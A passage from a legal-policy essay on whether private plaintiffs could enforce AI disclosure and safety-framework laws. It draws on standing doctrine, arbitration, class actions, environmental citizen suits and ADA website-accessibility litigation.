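After *TransUnion*, plaintiffs could still sue over being denied information, at least under laws that make that information public. In the D.C. Circuit's *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2022), a watchdog group complained that a political committee had reported about $9.6 million in spending without showing how much of it the committee had coordinated with Hillary Clinton's campaign. The trial judge thought the group already had the facts and only wanted a ruling that those facts amounted to a violation. The appeals court found that a breakdown of the spending would be new information, and called the law on this kind of injury "settled".

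But the same court had ruled in 2013 that Ralph Nader could not sue, because a legal duty to disclose was not enough without a concrete interest of his own in the information (opinion on FindLaw). The Third Circuit has been more generous in one respect. In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), it let renters sue a tenant-screening company that had omitted its data sources from their files, even though the law at issue gives people only their own records. The omission had made it harder for the renters to correct mistakes.

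Courts disagree most about *testers*, people who look for violations without meaning to buy anything. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue an agent who had falsely told her that no apartments were available, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful answers. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair, relied on that precedent when she sued hundreds of hotels. She had no plans to stay in them, but their booking websites did not say whether their rooms were accessible. Federal appeals courts split three to three on whether this kind of plaintiff has standing to sue.

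The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) but didn't resolve it. Laufer had dropped her cases after a court disciplined one of her lawyers, so the justices dismissed the appeal as moot, though they warned that they might not do so in a future case. Only Justice Thomas would have ruled on standing, and he would have held that Laufer lacked it. The Court still hasn't decided whether a company's failure to disclose information injures someone who wanted it only to check that the company had disclosed it.

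Testers would matter a great deal for AI, because one person with a script could open accounts on a thousand chatbots in an afternoon and check for the required notice. But a tester knows she is talking to a machine, which weakens her claim that she was misled. Her claim would be strongest if a chatbot said it was human when she asked, since that false answer would at least resemble the one in *Havens*.

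### Three plaintiffs

A user whose companion chatbot never disclosed that it was software has lost money or privacy if she paid for a subscription or confided medical secrets because she believed a person was reading her messages. Federal courts recognize both losses as injuries. If she knew all along that it was software, she can show a violation but no injury. Judges have been strict about requiring an injury in AI cases. Inside Class Actions describes a suit over Google's Gemini in which the plaintiffs listed sensitive data that the system "could have" accessed, but none that it had. The court found that they had no standing to seek damages, or to seek an injunction, since they could switch the feature off. According to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), a judge also dismissed a news publisher's claim that OpenAI had stripped copyright information from its articles, because the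 publisher could not show how this had harmed it.

California's SB 243 brings part of this test into state law. It lets people sue only if they have suffered an "injury in fact", the phrase federal courts use for standing. California judges could read the phrase more loosely than federal judges do, but a user who was never fooled would have trouble suing under either reading.

A researcher who wants an unpublished safety framework has a reasonable argument that she has been injured. The frontier laws resemble the election law in *Akins* because they require a company to publish a document, and someone who compares frameworks for a living can easily explain how the missing one would help her. But she has no right to sue under these laws, because New York and Illinois rule one out and California grants none. If a legislature added one, she could probably establish standing when a framework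 was missing altogether or skipped a required topic. Her case for standing would be weaker if she complained that a published framework was inadequate or that the company was ignoring it, because she would be asking a court to change the company's conduct, and no law promises her a further document.

Fear of a catastrophe led legislatures to pass these laws, but the citizen who sues over that fear has the weakest case, partly because everyone shares it. A risk of future harm can support an injunction only if the harm is imminent and substantial, and it can't support damages by itself. Curtis also sued over a fear, but he lived beside a plant that was discharging mercury. She would have to persuade a judge that one company's missing document made a disaster imminent and that publishing it would make the disaster less likely. She also couldn't create an injury by spending money on precautions,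 because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Court refused to count costs that people take on to avoid a speculative harm.

### State courts

Article III's injury requirement binds only federal courts. After *TransUnion*, the JD Supra article *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* predicted that plaintiffs might turn to state-law claims in state courts. Defendants often prefer federal court and can move many large cases there. But if a defendant then successfully argues that the plaintiff has no concrete injury, the federal judge normally sends the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

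A state can let people sue over a violation that caused them no further injury, as Illinois does for biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a fourteen-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the required consent. His mother did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused it. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that she did not need to show further injury, because the violation had taken away his control over his biometric data. If Illinois gave "aggrieved" people a right to sue under its AI laws, a missing notice might be enough to sue over.

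California, by contrast, narrowed who can sue. Its Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the public, even if they had lost nothing. In the early 2000s the Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, used it to sue large numbers of auto repair shops over violations that a state agency had posted online, and pressed the owners for quick settlements. The firm's lawyers gave up their licenses in 2003 while facing discipline. The next year voters approved Proposition 64, which added the rule that private plaintiffs must now meet: they must have lost money or property.

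The California Supreme Court interpreted that requirement loosely in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), holding that people who bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they would not have bought them otherwise. A chatbot subscriber who never saw a notice could similarly argue that she would not have paid if she had seen it. Neither a user of the free version nor the researcher could make that argument.

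Other states fall between these two. Technology Law's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws*, a law firm's advice to companies, points to Maine's chatbot disclosure law, which does not specify who may sue but classes a violation as an unfair trade practice, "practically inviting private enforcement". But Maine's general consumer statute allows private suits only by buyers who lost money or property. In New York, plaintiffs have used the state's general ban on deceptive practices, with mixed success, to sue over violations of laws that give them no right of action. The firm's lawyers also stress that a plaintiff who is allowed to sue may still recover no money. In California, a judge dismissed a claim over misleading discounts at the retailer Kohl's because no accepted way of measuring the buyer's loss produced a usable figure.

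### Arbitration clauses

A user with a good claim and a real injury may still have agreed not to go to court. Many consumer contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid customers to join their claims together, which often stops a user with $1,000 at stake from pursuing a claim. The Supreme Court has enforced such class waivers since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), even where state law would have invalidated them. In 2013 it enforced one even though proving a single claim would have cost more than the claim was worth.

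In 2025 OpenAI's terms for American consumers required arbitration and waived class actions, with thirty days to opt out, while Google's general terms sent disputes to the California courts. Arbitration clauses bind only people who accept them, so they don't stop a state attorney general, or someone who has never used the product, from suing. But a researcher who studies chatbots will usually have an account, and the company could argue that her claim over a missing framework falls under the terms she accepted. Even if she accepted them, under California law a contract cannot take away a consumer's right to seek an injunction that protects the general public (*McGill v. Citibank*, 2017).

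Plaintiffs' lawyers have turned arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them through *mass arbitration*, in which a law firm files thousands of individual claims at once and the company must pay an administrative fee on each. DoorDash faced almost $12 million in such fees, about $1,900 a claim, when some 6,250 couriers filed in 2019. The company owes the fees before anyone decides whether the claims have merit, so they raise the amount it would pay to settle, just as legal costs do in court. The fee could exceed the value of a $1,000 claim over a missing chatbot notice. Companies have responded with terms that group similar claims into batches, and Technology Law recommends arbitration agreements with fee structures that can withstand a mass filing.

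### When AI harms suit a class action

Where no waiver applies, a class action lets one plaintiff sue for everyone in the same position. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, argues that AI laws will need class actions because cases about algorithms require experts and long disputes over evidence, and a class can spread that expense over thousands of people. Coleman (2026), in *Private Enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Age*, finds the case for class actions convincing but notes that Wilf-Townsend mostly avoids the debate over whether private enforcement is worth having.

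A court will certify a class only if its members' claims have enough in common, and AI can make claims either more or less alike. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a huge class of employees alleging discrimination because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion. If one algorithm had made all those decisions, the employees could have challenged it together. Wilf-Townsend calls this the homogenizing effect and sees it in lawsuits over RealPage's rent-setting software, which many landlords use.

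Chatbots tend to have the opposite effect because, unlike a web page that shows every customer the same words, a chatbot adapts to each user. Its answers are also partly random, so even two users in identical circumstances may get different ones. Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage whose chatbot steers customers toward products that earn the firm more. It recommended them to 5,000 people, and an unbiased chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000, but nobody can tell which 1,000 were wrongly steered. Wilf-Townsend proposes calculating the damages for 1,000 people and giving each of the 5,000 a fifth of a full share. Courts have so far been reluctant to do this in comparable cases over toxic products.

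Legislatures can make classes easier to certify by attaching liability to what a company does before anyone uses its product. Whether a developer trained its model on a set of books is much the same question for every author, but whether the model later reproduced a book must be settled separately for each one. Legislatures can also let people sue without proving that a violation had consequences. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant claimed that an AI-scored video interview was an illegal lie detector test. On that theory, CVS would be liable to everyone who took the interview, whatever their score.

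By this reasoning, a class action works well when a notice is missing from every conversation. It works badly for the far more serious failure to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, because the court would have to examine what each user wrote and what the chatbot replied.

Federal standing rules partly correct this. *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion* (2021), a post by defense lawyers on the Class Defense Blog, emphasizes that every class member needs a concrete harm to recover damages. A class of users who merely missed a notice should therefore fail in federal court, but it could go ahead in a state that follows the Illinois approach.

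Federal court opinions so far include few AI class actions and nothing resembling a frontier-safety case. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examined 559 federal opinions from 2006 to 2026 in disputes involving AI. It counted 37 class actions, 25 of them relying on consumer protection statutes, and found no litigation over certifying AI systems as safe. The sample leaves out state courts and arbitration, where suits that need no proof of harm are most likely to end up.

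## Violations found in published records: environmental citizen suits

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, polluters supply most of the evidence that citizens use to sue them. A group can find violations without an informant by comparing a polluter's permit with its discharge reports, both of which are public. The act is therefore a good test of what private plaintiffs do when violations are easy to detect, and of whether the violations that are easiest to prove are also worth stopping.

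### From permit to penalty

A factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge into a river, and the permit usually sets numeric limits. Suppose a metal plant may discharge a monthly average of 2 milligrams of zinc per liter of wastewater. The plant has to sample its wastewater and report the results to the state, often every month. Its June report shows an average of 3 milligrams. Anyone can look up both numbers. The company will have trouble disputing a report it signed, and knowingly filing a false one is a crime.

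Liability is strict, so a citizen group doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or that the zinc killed any fish. The group still needs a member with standing, such as the neighbor in *Laidlaw* who stayed away from the river.

At least 60 days before suing, the group must notify the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). During that time, the company can comply or the government can take over the case. If the state or federal government has already gone to court over the violation and is prosecuting diligently, the group cannot sue. Laidlaw tried to exploit this rule by drafting the state's complaint against itself and paying the filing fee, but the judge did not count that as diligent prosecution.

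Many cases go no further than the notice. The law professor James May counted an average of 650 notices a year under several environmental statutes between 1995 and early 2002, but only about 70 federal suits (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021, *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*). The count doesn't show how many of the other companies fixed the problem, paid a private settlement or heard nothing more. Sometimes a notice prompts the government to act. In 2025 a Texas group announced it would sue over plastic pollution near Seadrift, and the state investigated and filed its own case first (Earthjustice, *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*).

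If the group sues and wins, the judge can order the plant to comply and impose a penalty of up to about $68,000 per day for each violation. Courts have treated a breach of a monthly average limit as a violation on every day of the month, so the June zinc reading alone could cost the company about $2 million. Judges usually set much smaller penalties, after considering how serious the violation was and how much the company saved by not complying. The penalty goes to the Treasury, and the group can recover its lawyers' fees.

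These suits work best when the permit states exactly what the plant must do. In March 2025 the Supreme Court held that the EPA had exceeded its authority by making permit holders liable for the quality of the water they discharge into (Beveridge & Diamond, *Clean Water Act Citizen Suits in the Spotlight*, 2025). Plaintiffs can no longer sue over some of the vaguer permit terms, but the ruling doesn't affect limits on what a plant itself discharges.

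### Violations that have stopped

Gwaltney of Smithfield, a Virginia meatpacker, repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. Two environmental groups sued in June 1984, a few weeks after the company's last reported violation. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) that the Clean Water Act does not allow citizen suits over wholly past violations. The act allows suits against a defendant alleged "to be in violation", in the present tense, and the Court reasoned that giving a company 60 days' notice would serve little purpose if the company could no longer avoid a suit by complying.

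Plaintiffs therefore have to allege in good faith that the violation is continuing or likely to recur. The groups in *Gwaltney* eventually proved this for the company's nitrogen discharges but not for its chlorine discharges, and the penalty fell from $1.3 million to about $290,000. It is still easy to sue a plant that exceeds its limits every few months, since its own reports reveal the pattern, but it is usually harder to sue over a single spill. Congress later amended the Clean Air Act to allow suits over repeated past violations but did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act.

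### Suits over unfiled reports

The closest environmental match to an AI disclosure duty is the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which Congress passed after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Companies that store hazardous chemicals must send a yearly inventory to state and local emergency planners and the fire department. Many manufacturers must also report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. These duties don't limit what a company may store or release. Citizens can sue a company that doesn't file, after giving 60 days' notice.

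A Chicago steel company had filed none of its required reports since the first ones were due in 1988. Citizens for a Better Environment, an advocacy group, sent it a notice in 1995, and the company filed all its overdue reports before the 60-day notice period ended. The group sued anyway, asking for penalties, its costs and the right to inspect the company's records. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed.

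The Court assumed that going without the reports might have injured the group's members, but held that nothing the group asked for would remedy that injury:

- The members already had the reports.
- The penalties would go to the Treasury, and seeing a past offender punished does not compensate anyone for missing information.
- An order against future violations would help only if the company seemed likely to offend again, which the group had not alleged.
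- The group could not create standing by suing for the cost of the suit.

The company therefore paid nothing in private litigation for seven years of unfiled reports, though the EPA could still have sought penalties. The notice did get the reports filed without a trial, but residents and firefighters had gone without the information since 1988. A company in the same position has little reason to file before somebody complains, and the group that complains is not paid for its work.

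*Gwaltney* and *Steel Co.* probably weaken disclosure duties more than pollution limits. A plant that discharges too much zinc may need new equipment, which it can rarely install in 60 days. But a company can file an overdue form, or post a missing AI safety framework, in an afternoon.

### Who sues, and where

Adelman and Reilly-Diakun analyzed about 5,600 federal environmental cases from Justice Department records for 2001 to 2016 and supplemented them with a search of court filings. Most of the suits challenged federal government decisions. By their estimate, only 18% were enforcement actions against private parties. The filings included 784 citizen suits under the Clean Water Act, 320 under the main hazardous-waste law and 148 under the Clean Air Act. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun attribute the higher number of Clean Water Act suits partly to the Act's monitoring reports, which make violations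 easy to find.

Clean Water Act citizen suits are still rare compared with government enforcement. The article gives their number as 1.6% of roughly 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions, but this seems to count only 170 suits from a sample. Counting all 784 suits would raise the figure to about 7%.

The suits also aren't concentrated where government enforcement is weakest. California and Washington accounted for 40% of the sampled suits against private parties, and a single group filed 40% of California's. Texas and Louisiana, which are heavily industrialized, had few suits for their size. Mark Ryan found a similar pattern in 567 Clean Water Act suits from 2007 to 2016, with 219 in California, one in New Jersey and none in Michigan.

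Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also ran a regression on the number of pollution cases in each state. Having more environmental groups predicted more cases, as did being in the Ninth Circuit, the western federal appeals court that these groups tend to favor. The rigor of the state's own enforcement was not detectably related to the number of cases. A comparison of fifty states is weak evidence about causes, and this one included suits against the government. But *Reevaluating Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020), which examined suits under the Endangered Species Act and the law on environmental impact statements, also found little sign that citizen suits make up for lax administrations.

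Private suits may replace some public enforcement. Langpap and Shimshack (2010) found evidence of this in 54 Clean Water Act cases against public sewage plants, according to Adelman and Reilly-Diakun. If officials do less when a citizen group sues, each private suit adds less than one suit's worth of enforcement. The sample was small, though, and a state may treat a city's sewage plant more gently than a private factory.

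These studies count suits and government actions but don't measure safety gains. To measure those, a researcher would have to compare discharges at plants that citizen groups sued with discharges at similar plants they didn't sue. This is hard because groups choose plants with bad records, and a plant's record may improve after an unusually bad year even if nobody sues. *Stand or Deliver* (Adler 2001) questions the common assumption that restricting citizen suits must be bad for the environment, and the evidence on filings can't refute that doubt.

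### Do citizen groups choose easy cases?

Greve (1990) argues in *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* that Congress kept expanding citizen suits to please environmental groups, not because the suits worked well. Greve says fees had created something like an enforcement cartel that almost always sued private industry and almost never the government. Later data fit this poorly. Kristi Smith found that small citizen groups filed 60% of the suits between 1995 and 2000, and that a third were against public defendants.

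The complaint fits California's industrial stormwater cases better. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes a few law firms that find targets in a state database, send them template notices of 15 to 30 pages, and rely on the cost of a defense to bring about settlements, which are often confidential. The article is written for the businesses that receive these notices. Since 2010 the suits have led to more than 150 federal consent judgments.

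In one of these settlements, Universal Molding, an aluminum manufacturer in Los Angeles County, agreed to pay about $325,000. The plaintiff, LA Waterkeeper, received $40,000 for monitoring compliance, and its lawyers received $185,500. The other $100,000 went to environmental projects run by third parties. Such payments often go to the Rose Foundation, a grant-maker that has at times given large sums to the groups that bring these suits.

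This is close to what the fee arithmetic predicts. But the breakdown leaves out Universal Molding's stormwater improvements, which the company paid for separately. The value of the case depends mostly on how much metal those improvements kept out of the runoff, which the article does not estimate.

Defenders can reply that a monitoring report measures the pollution itself. If a plant reports 3 milligrams of zinc against a limit of 2, it has put 50 percent more zinc into the river than regulators allowed. So the easiest violation to prove is also a substantive one, unlike a release date missing from a web page.

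The reply holds only to the extent that the reports reflect harm. A group can also sue because a report was late or a stormwater plan was incomplete. Under California's stormwater permit, a reading above the benchmark requires the company to find the cause and improve its controls, but is not itself a violation. The reports also expose plants that sample honestly but may miss those that cheat on their samples.

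Citizens sometimes catch violations that a company hasn't reported. Diane Wilson, a fisherwoman in Texas, sued the plastics manufacturer Formosa and obtained a $50 million settlement. Her evidence included plastic pellets that she and other volunteers had spent years collecting by hand from the water and the shore. Few lawyers who depended on fees would have paid for that work.

Adelman and Reilly-Diakun make two arguments against the charge that environmental groups file easy cases to collect fees. First, these groups win more often than other plaintiffs. This is weak evidence, since a group that looked for easy cases would also win more often. Second, the groups received fees in only 17% of their cases, and the prospect of fees did not predict where people filed pollution suits. But these figures come almost entirely from suits against the federal government. The Justice Department seldom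 records what a private company pays, so the figures are of little use for judging cases like Universal Molding's.

Officials who saw the notices provide better evidence. In a 1984 study by the Environmental Law Institute for the EPA, they said that many of the notices concerned violations that deserved government action but that the agency had missed or had not made a priority.

Citizens can petition the government to protect an endangered species and sue if it misses the deadline for a decision. A missed deadline is very easy to prove, yet Eric Biber and Berry Brosi found that the species in citizen petitions and suits were under greater threat, on average, than those the Fish and Wildlife Service had chosen itself. The Government Accountability Office found that settling the suits forced the agency to delay other required work. Still, the plaintiffs used a technical violation to address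 a serious problem, probably because they cared about the animals.

### Fifteen years against ExxonMobil

Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil under the Clean Air Act in 2010 over its refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, east of Houston. They built the suit as they would a water case, from violations the company had reported to the state. Over eight years, the company had committed more than 16,000 violations at the complex and released more than 10 million pounds of pollution, including cancer-causing chemicals, according to KWBU (2025).

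Finding the violations was easier than securing a penalty for them. After a trial in 2014, the judge refused to impose any penalty, and an appeals court told him to reconsider. In 2017 he set the penalty at nearly $20 million. The appeals court sent the case back again for him to determine which violations might have affected the groups' members, and he reduced the penalty to $14.25 million. The full appeals court left that amount in place in December 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear ExxonMobil's appeal on June 30, 2025. The Harris County Attorney's Office called the penalty the largest ever in a Clean Air Act citizen suit (*Harris County Attorney Menefee Responds to Supreme Court Decision Rejecting ExxonMobil Appeal*, 2025).

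The case shows that suits built on published reports can be serious, but it is weaker evidence that they deter violations. ExxonMobil made about $34 billion in profit in 2024, so the record penalty equaled less than four hours of profit. If a suit over violations that the defendant itself reported can take fifteen years, few groups can afford to bring one against a company this determined to fight.

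### Filings in 2025 and 2026

Federal environmental enforcement declined sharply in 2025. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, counted 16 federal lawsuits against polluters, compared with 67 in President Biden's first year and 86 in President Trump's first year, 2017 (Reilly 2026, *Watchdog*). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, counted 21 over a slightly different period. Settlements with polluters fell from 112 in 2021 to 40 (Environmental Integrity Project, *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term*). At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year. The EPA called the watchdog's report "erroneous" and said it was aiming for swift compliance (Michigan Public 2026).

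Citizen groups responded to a similar drop in federal enforcement in the early 1980s by sending many more notices of intent to sue. EPA referrals to the Justice Department fell from 184 in 1979 to 47 in 1982, and citizens' notices rose from 6 in 1981 to 178 in 1984.

Nobody has yet published a comparable count for 2025 and 2026. Lawyers for companies say they are seeing more cases. Bloomberg Tax's *Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds* (2026) reports that one firm's clients received four notices in three weeks, but that the increase is "hard to quantify". The law firm Frantz Ward's *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks* reports a surge but gives no number.

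Court statistics show no surge in environmental litigation as a whole. TRAC's *Environmental Matters Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) counted 48 new federal environmental cases that month, and the six-month average was 21.2% lower than a year earlier. That total includes the government's own suits, so citizen suits could have risen modestly even as the total fell. Rea's study of 25,775 suits, in Issues in Science and Technology (2025), found that environmental cases had declined since the late 1980s, to 415 in 2022.

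Limited money and staff restrict what citizen groups can do. Howard Learner, who directs the Environmental Law and Policy Center, told Bloomberg Tax that groups like his cannot replace federal enforcement and "have to pick our spots". Citizen groups also can't bring criminal charges, which prosecutors tend to reserve for the worst violations.

Courts have so far continued to allow these suits. The Supreme Court declined to hear a case about the Port of Tacoma on the same day it rejected ExxonMobil's appeal. As a result, citizens in most of the country can still enforce terms of state-issued water permits that go beyond federal requirements (Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Cases Seeking to Narrow Citizen Suit Enforcement*).

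The Trump administration has since claimed the power to end citizen suits altogether, in a case against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In June 2025 the civil rights organization NAACP gave notice that it would sue over unpermitted gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. Later that month the company got a permit for some of the turbines, and the others were removed without a suit. In April 2026 the NAACP sued over turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, that power a second data center, alleging that they lack required permits and pollution controls. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that the temporary turbines needed no permit.

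The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, although the EPA had not brought its own case. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, 2026, finding that Congress had given the government one way to block a citizen suit, by starting and diligently prosecuting its own case. Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP, arguing that the Constitution puts the executive branch in charge of enforcing federal law, including any decision not to enforce it (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that Brown has also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit.

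If higher courts accepted the department's argument, citizens could enforce federal pollution law only when the president did not object, and Congress would lose its main political reason for allowing them to sue. State laws would be less vulnerable to this argument, because the president has no constitutional duty to execute them.

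## Violations found by scanning: ADA website suits

Anyone can look for accessibility faults in a website by running a free scanning program on it, without needing the company to report anything, whereas Clean Water Act plaintiffs depend on readings that polluters report. Suits over inaccessible websites are therefore the closest existing match to suits over an AI notice or document that is required on a public web page. Plaintiffs have filed more than 2,000 of these website suits a year in federal court since 2018.

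These suits rely on Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil rights law, which bars businesses that serve the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, from discriminating against disabled customers. The typical plaintiff is blind and uses a *screen reader*, a program that reads web pages aloud. It can describe a photograph only if the page's code includes a written description. If the code doesn't label the boxes on an order form, the user hears that there is a box but not what to type in it. Computers can display, enlarge or speak the same text. Goldstein and Care (2013), in *Disability Rights and Access to the Digital World*, read the law as requiring that this flexibility be used to end separate and unequal treatment.

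### From scan to settlement

A plaintiff who wins under Title III gets an injunction and lawyers' fees, but no damages. Some state laws do provide for damages. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act sets a minimum of $4,000 per violation, and New York's human rights laws allow compensation.

Lawyers measure websites against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which an international standards body publishes. The guidelines require, for example, that images have text descriptions and that text contrast with its background. A scanner checks the rules that software can test and lists the failures within seconds. Plaintiffs' firms use scanners to find their targets, according to QualiBooth (2026), a company that sells such scans.

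The lawyer can then put the faults into a template complaint. In a 2026 court filing about a class action against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, the Justice Department said the plaintiff's lawyers had "filed the same exact lawsuit" in over 500 cases between 2019 and 2023. Their client had brought 20 cases in two years, alleging the same four barriers each time. Most of the 500 cases ended in undisclosed individual settlements (Jenkins, Launey and Egan, 2026).

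Settlements are usually confidential, so most information about their size comes from companies that sell accessibility products. UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024* puts damages, where the law allows them, in the four- to five-figure range and attributes most of the cost to lawyers' fees. AudioEye, another seller, gives no amounts but, consistent with the earlier settlement arithmetic, says that settling costs a defendant far less than going to court and that resolving a demand letter quickly costs far less than either.

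### A law without a technical standard

No regulation specifies what a private company's website must do to comply with Title III. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 as the standard for state and local governments but not for businesses, and it has since extended the governments' deadlines. It has written WCAG into many of its settlements with companies, but in the Fashion Nova filing it said that it does not endorse WCAG as the "appropriate or necessary standard" under Title III. Seyfarth Shaw (2026), a law firm that defends businesses, expects no new Title III regulations. A bipartisan bill in Congress, H.R. 3417, would set uniform standards.

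Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's Pizza in 2016 because he couldn't order a pizza through its website or app. Domino's argued that it could not fairly be held liable without a technical standard to follow, and the trial judge dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2019, reasoning that the ADA had long required businesses to communicate effectively with disabled customers, even though it let them choose how. In 2021 the trial judge found that the website violated the ADA, ordered Domino's to bring it up to WCAG 2.0 and awarded Robles $4,000 under California law.

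Without an official accessibility standard, a company will find it hard to end a suit by repairing its site. Under *Buckhannon*, a defendant that fixes everything before any ruling should owe no attorney's fees on the federal claim, but it must convince the judge that the site is now accessible. Even if it does, a state claim for damages survives the repair. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* explains that most cases settle because businesses with inaccessible sites have few defenses.

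The uncertainty also raises plaintiffs' costs. Even a long list of WCAG failures doesn't prove a violation by itself, because Title III guarantees equal access but doesn't require sites to follow the guidelines. A plaintiff who goes to trial may need an expert to show that the faults kept her from using the site. Both sides therefore have reason to settle before anyone investigates how much the faults affected her use of it.

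### Who sues whom

The most careful yearly counts come from the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, whose staff search court records by keyword and then check thousands of entries by hand. Launey and Vu (2026) report 814 federal website suits in 2017 and 2,258 in 2018. Filings peaked at 3,255 in 2022, fell to 2,452 in 2024 and rose to 3,117 in 2025. Launey and Vu attribute the 2025 rise partly to new plaintiffs' lawyers entering the field.

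These figures leave out state courts. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) counts another 1,919 suits in New York and California state courts. Its federal total of 3,195 is close to Seyfarth's. But it reports a slight decline from 2024, while Seyfarth found a 27% rise, so the two must have counted 2024 suits very differently.

Seyfarth has not yet published a website count for 2026. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 Title III suits of all kinds in the first half of the year, 9% more than a year earlier. Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) lists 160 federal website suits for that month. Seyfarth counted 281 in October 2025, but the gap doesn't show a decline, because Accessibility.com's *2024 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) counted only about half as many suits as Seyfarth did for 2024.

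Plaintiffs file where judges are receptive. New York's federal courts received 1,021 website suits in 2025, while California's received four. Appeals courts in California have held that the ADA doesn't cover businesses that exist only online, but most federal trial judges in New York have held that it does. New York's judges have recently demanded more detail about standing, and many plaintiffs have moved to state court in response.

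A few firms and plaintiffs bring most of the cases. Accessibility.com reviewed 92 of the October 2026 complaints and found that repeat plaintiffs had brought 97% of them. One firm, Gottlieb & Associates, filed 34%, down from 55% in September. One plaintiff, Nelson Fernandez, had filed 117 earlier cases. In Minnesota, a single firm filed 121 of the 124 Title III suits of all kinds in the first half of 2026, so private enforcement there would nearly stop if that firm closed.

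UsableNet found that 64% of the suits in 2025 were against companies with less than $25 million in annual revenue. But nearly all American businesses are below that line, so larger companies are sued at a higher rate. Of the 500 leading online retailers, 36% were sued at least once that year. UsableNet says this is because a plaintiff must give a plausible reason for visiting the site and wanting to return, which is easier with a well-known shop. This standing requirement may therefore direct some suits at widely used websites.

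### Plaintiffs without lawyers

People who represent themselves, known as *pro se* plaintiffs, are filing more ADA cases. Vu (2025) counted 1,774 of their federal Title III suits in 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, a 40% rise in the monthly average. The count includes suits about physical premises as well as websites.

Vu, a defense lawyer at Seyfarth, believes most of the pro se plaintiffs the firm encounters use AI. Their briefs cite cases that don't exist, misdescribe real rulings and sometimes arrive sooner than anyone could have typed them. This is good evidence about the cases Vu's team has seen, but it doesn't show how much of the national increase AI caused.

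The growth is surprising under the fee model, because Title III provides no damages and courts do not award lawyers' fees to plaintiffs who have no lawyer. These plaintiffs can hope only for damages from an added state claim, a settlement or the removal of the barrier.

AI also changes how these plaintiffs behave after filing. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom 2026), Vu explains that plaintiffs' lawyers used to choose cases they could win and motions that would work, because their time cost money. Pro se plaintiffs with a chatbot don't have that limit, and some have answered Vu's filings within an hour. A lawyer who defends employers told Strom that pro se cases cost about 10% to 15% more than typical employment claims, which should also raise settlements.

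Judges have begun to punish the worst conduct. A database of rulings that found improper use of AI recorded 52 in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. Some of the new plaintiffs presumably have good claims that no lawyer would take. Strom found accounts of people who had used AI to win, but no data on how often that happens.

### What a settlement buys

A company can pay the plaintiff and fix little of its website. Accessibility specialists disagree about how often this happens, and neither of the two cited here offers data. Groves, writing early in the first Trump administration, believed that legal threats had a "very real and almost immediate effect" on accessibility. 216digital, a company that sells accessibility services, complains that settlements may satisfy the plaintiff and leave wider problems unfixed.

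The Fashion Nova case offers a rare look at settlement terms, because a judge must approve class settlements in public. After five years of litigation, the retailer agreed to pay about $2.43 million to blind Californians who filed claims, up to $4,000 per household. The plaintiffs' lawyers sought $2.52 million in fees and costs. Class members in other states would receive only a promise that the company would modify its site "as needed" to conform substantially to WCAG. The agreement allowed the lawyers to audit the site but did not require them to.

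In February 2026, the Department of Justice asked the judge to reject the deal, arguing that the deal enriched the lawyers and included no way to confirm or enforce the repairs. The department's consultant also found that blind class members would have trouble using the claims website. The judge heard the request for approval on February 12, and published accounts of the case do not yet include a ruling.

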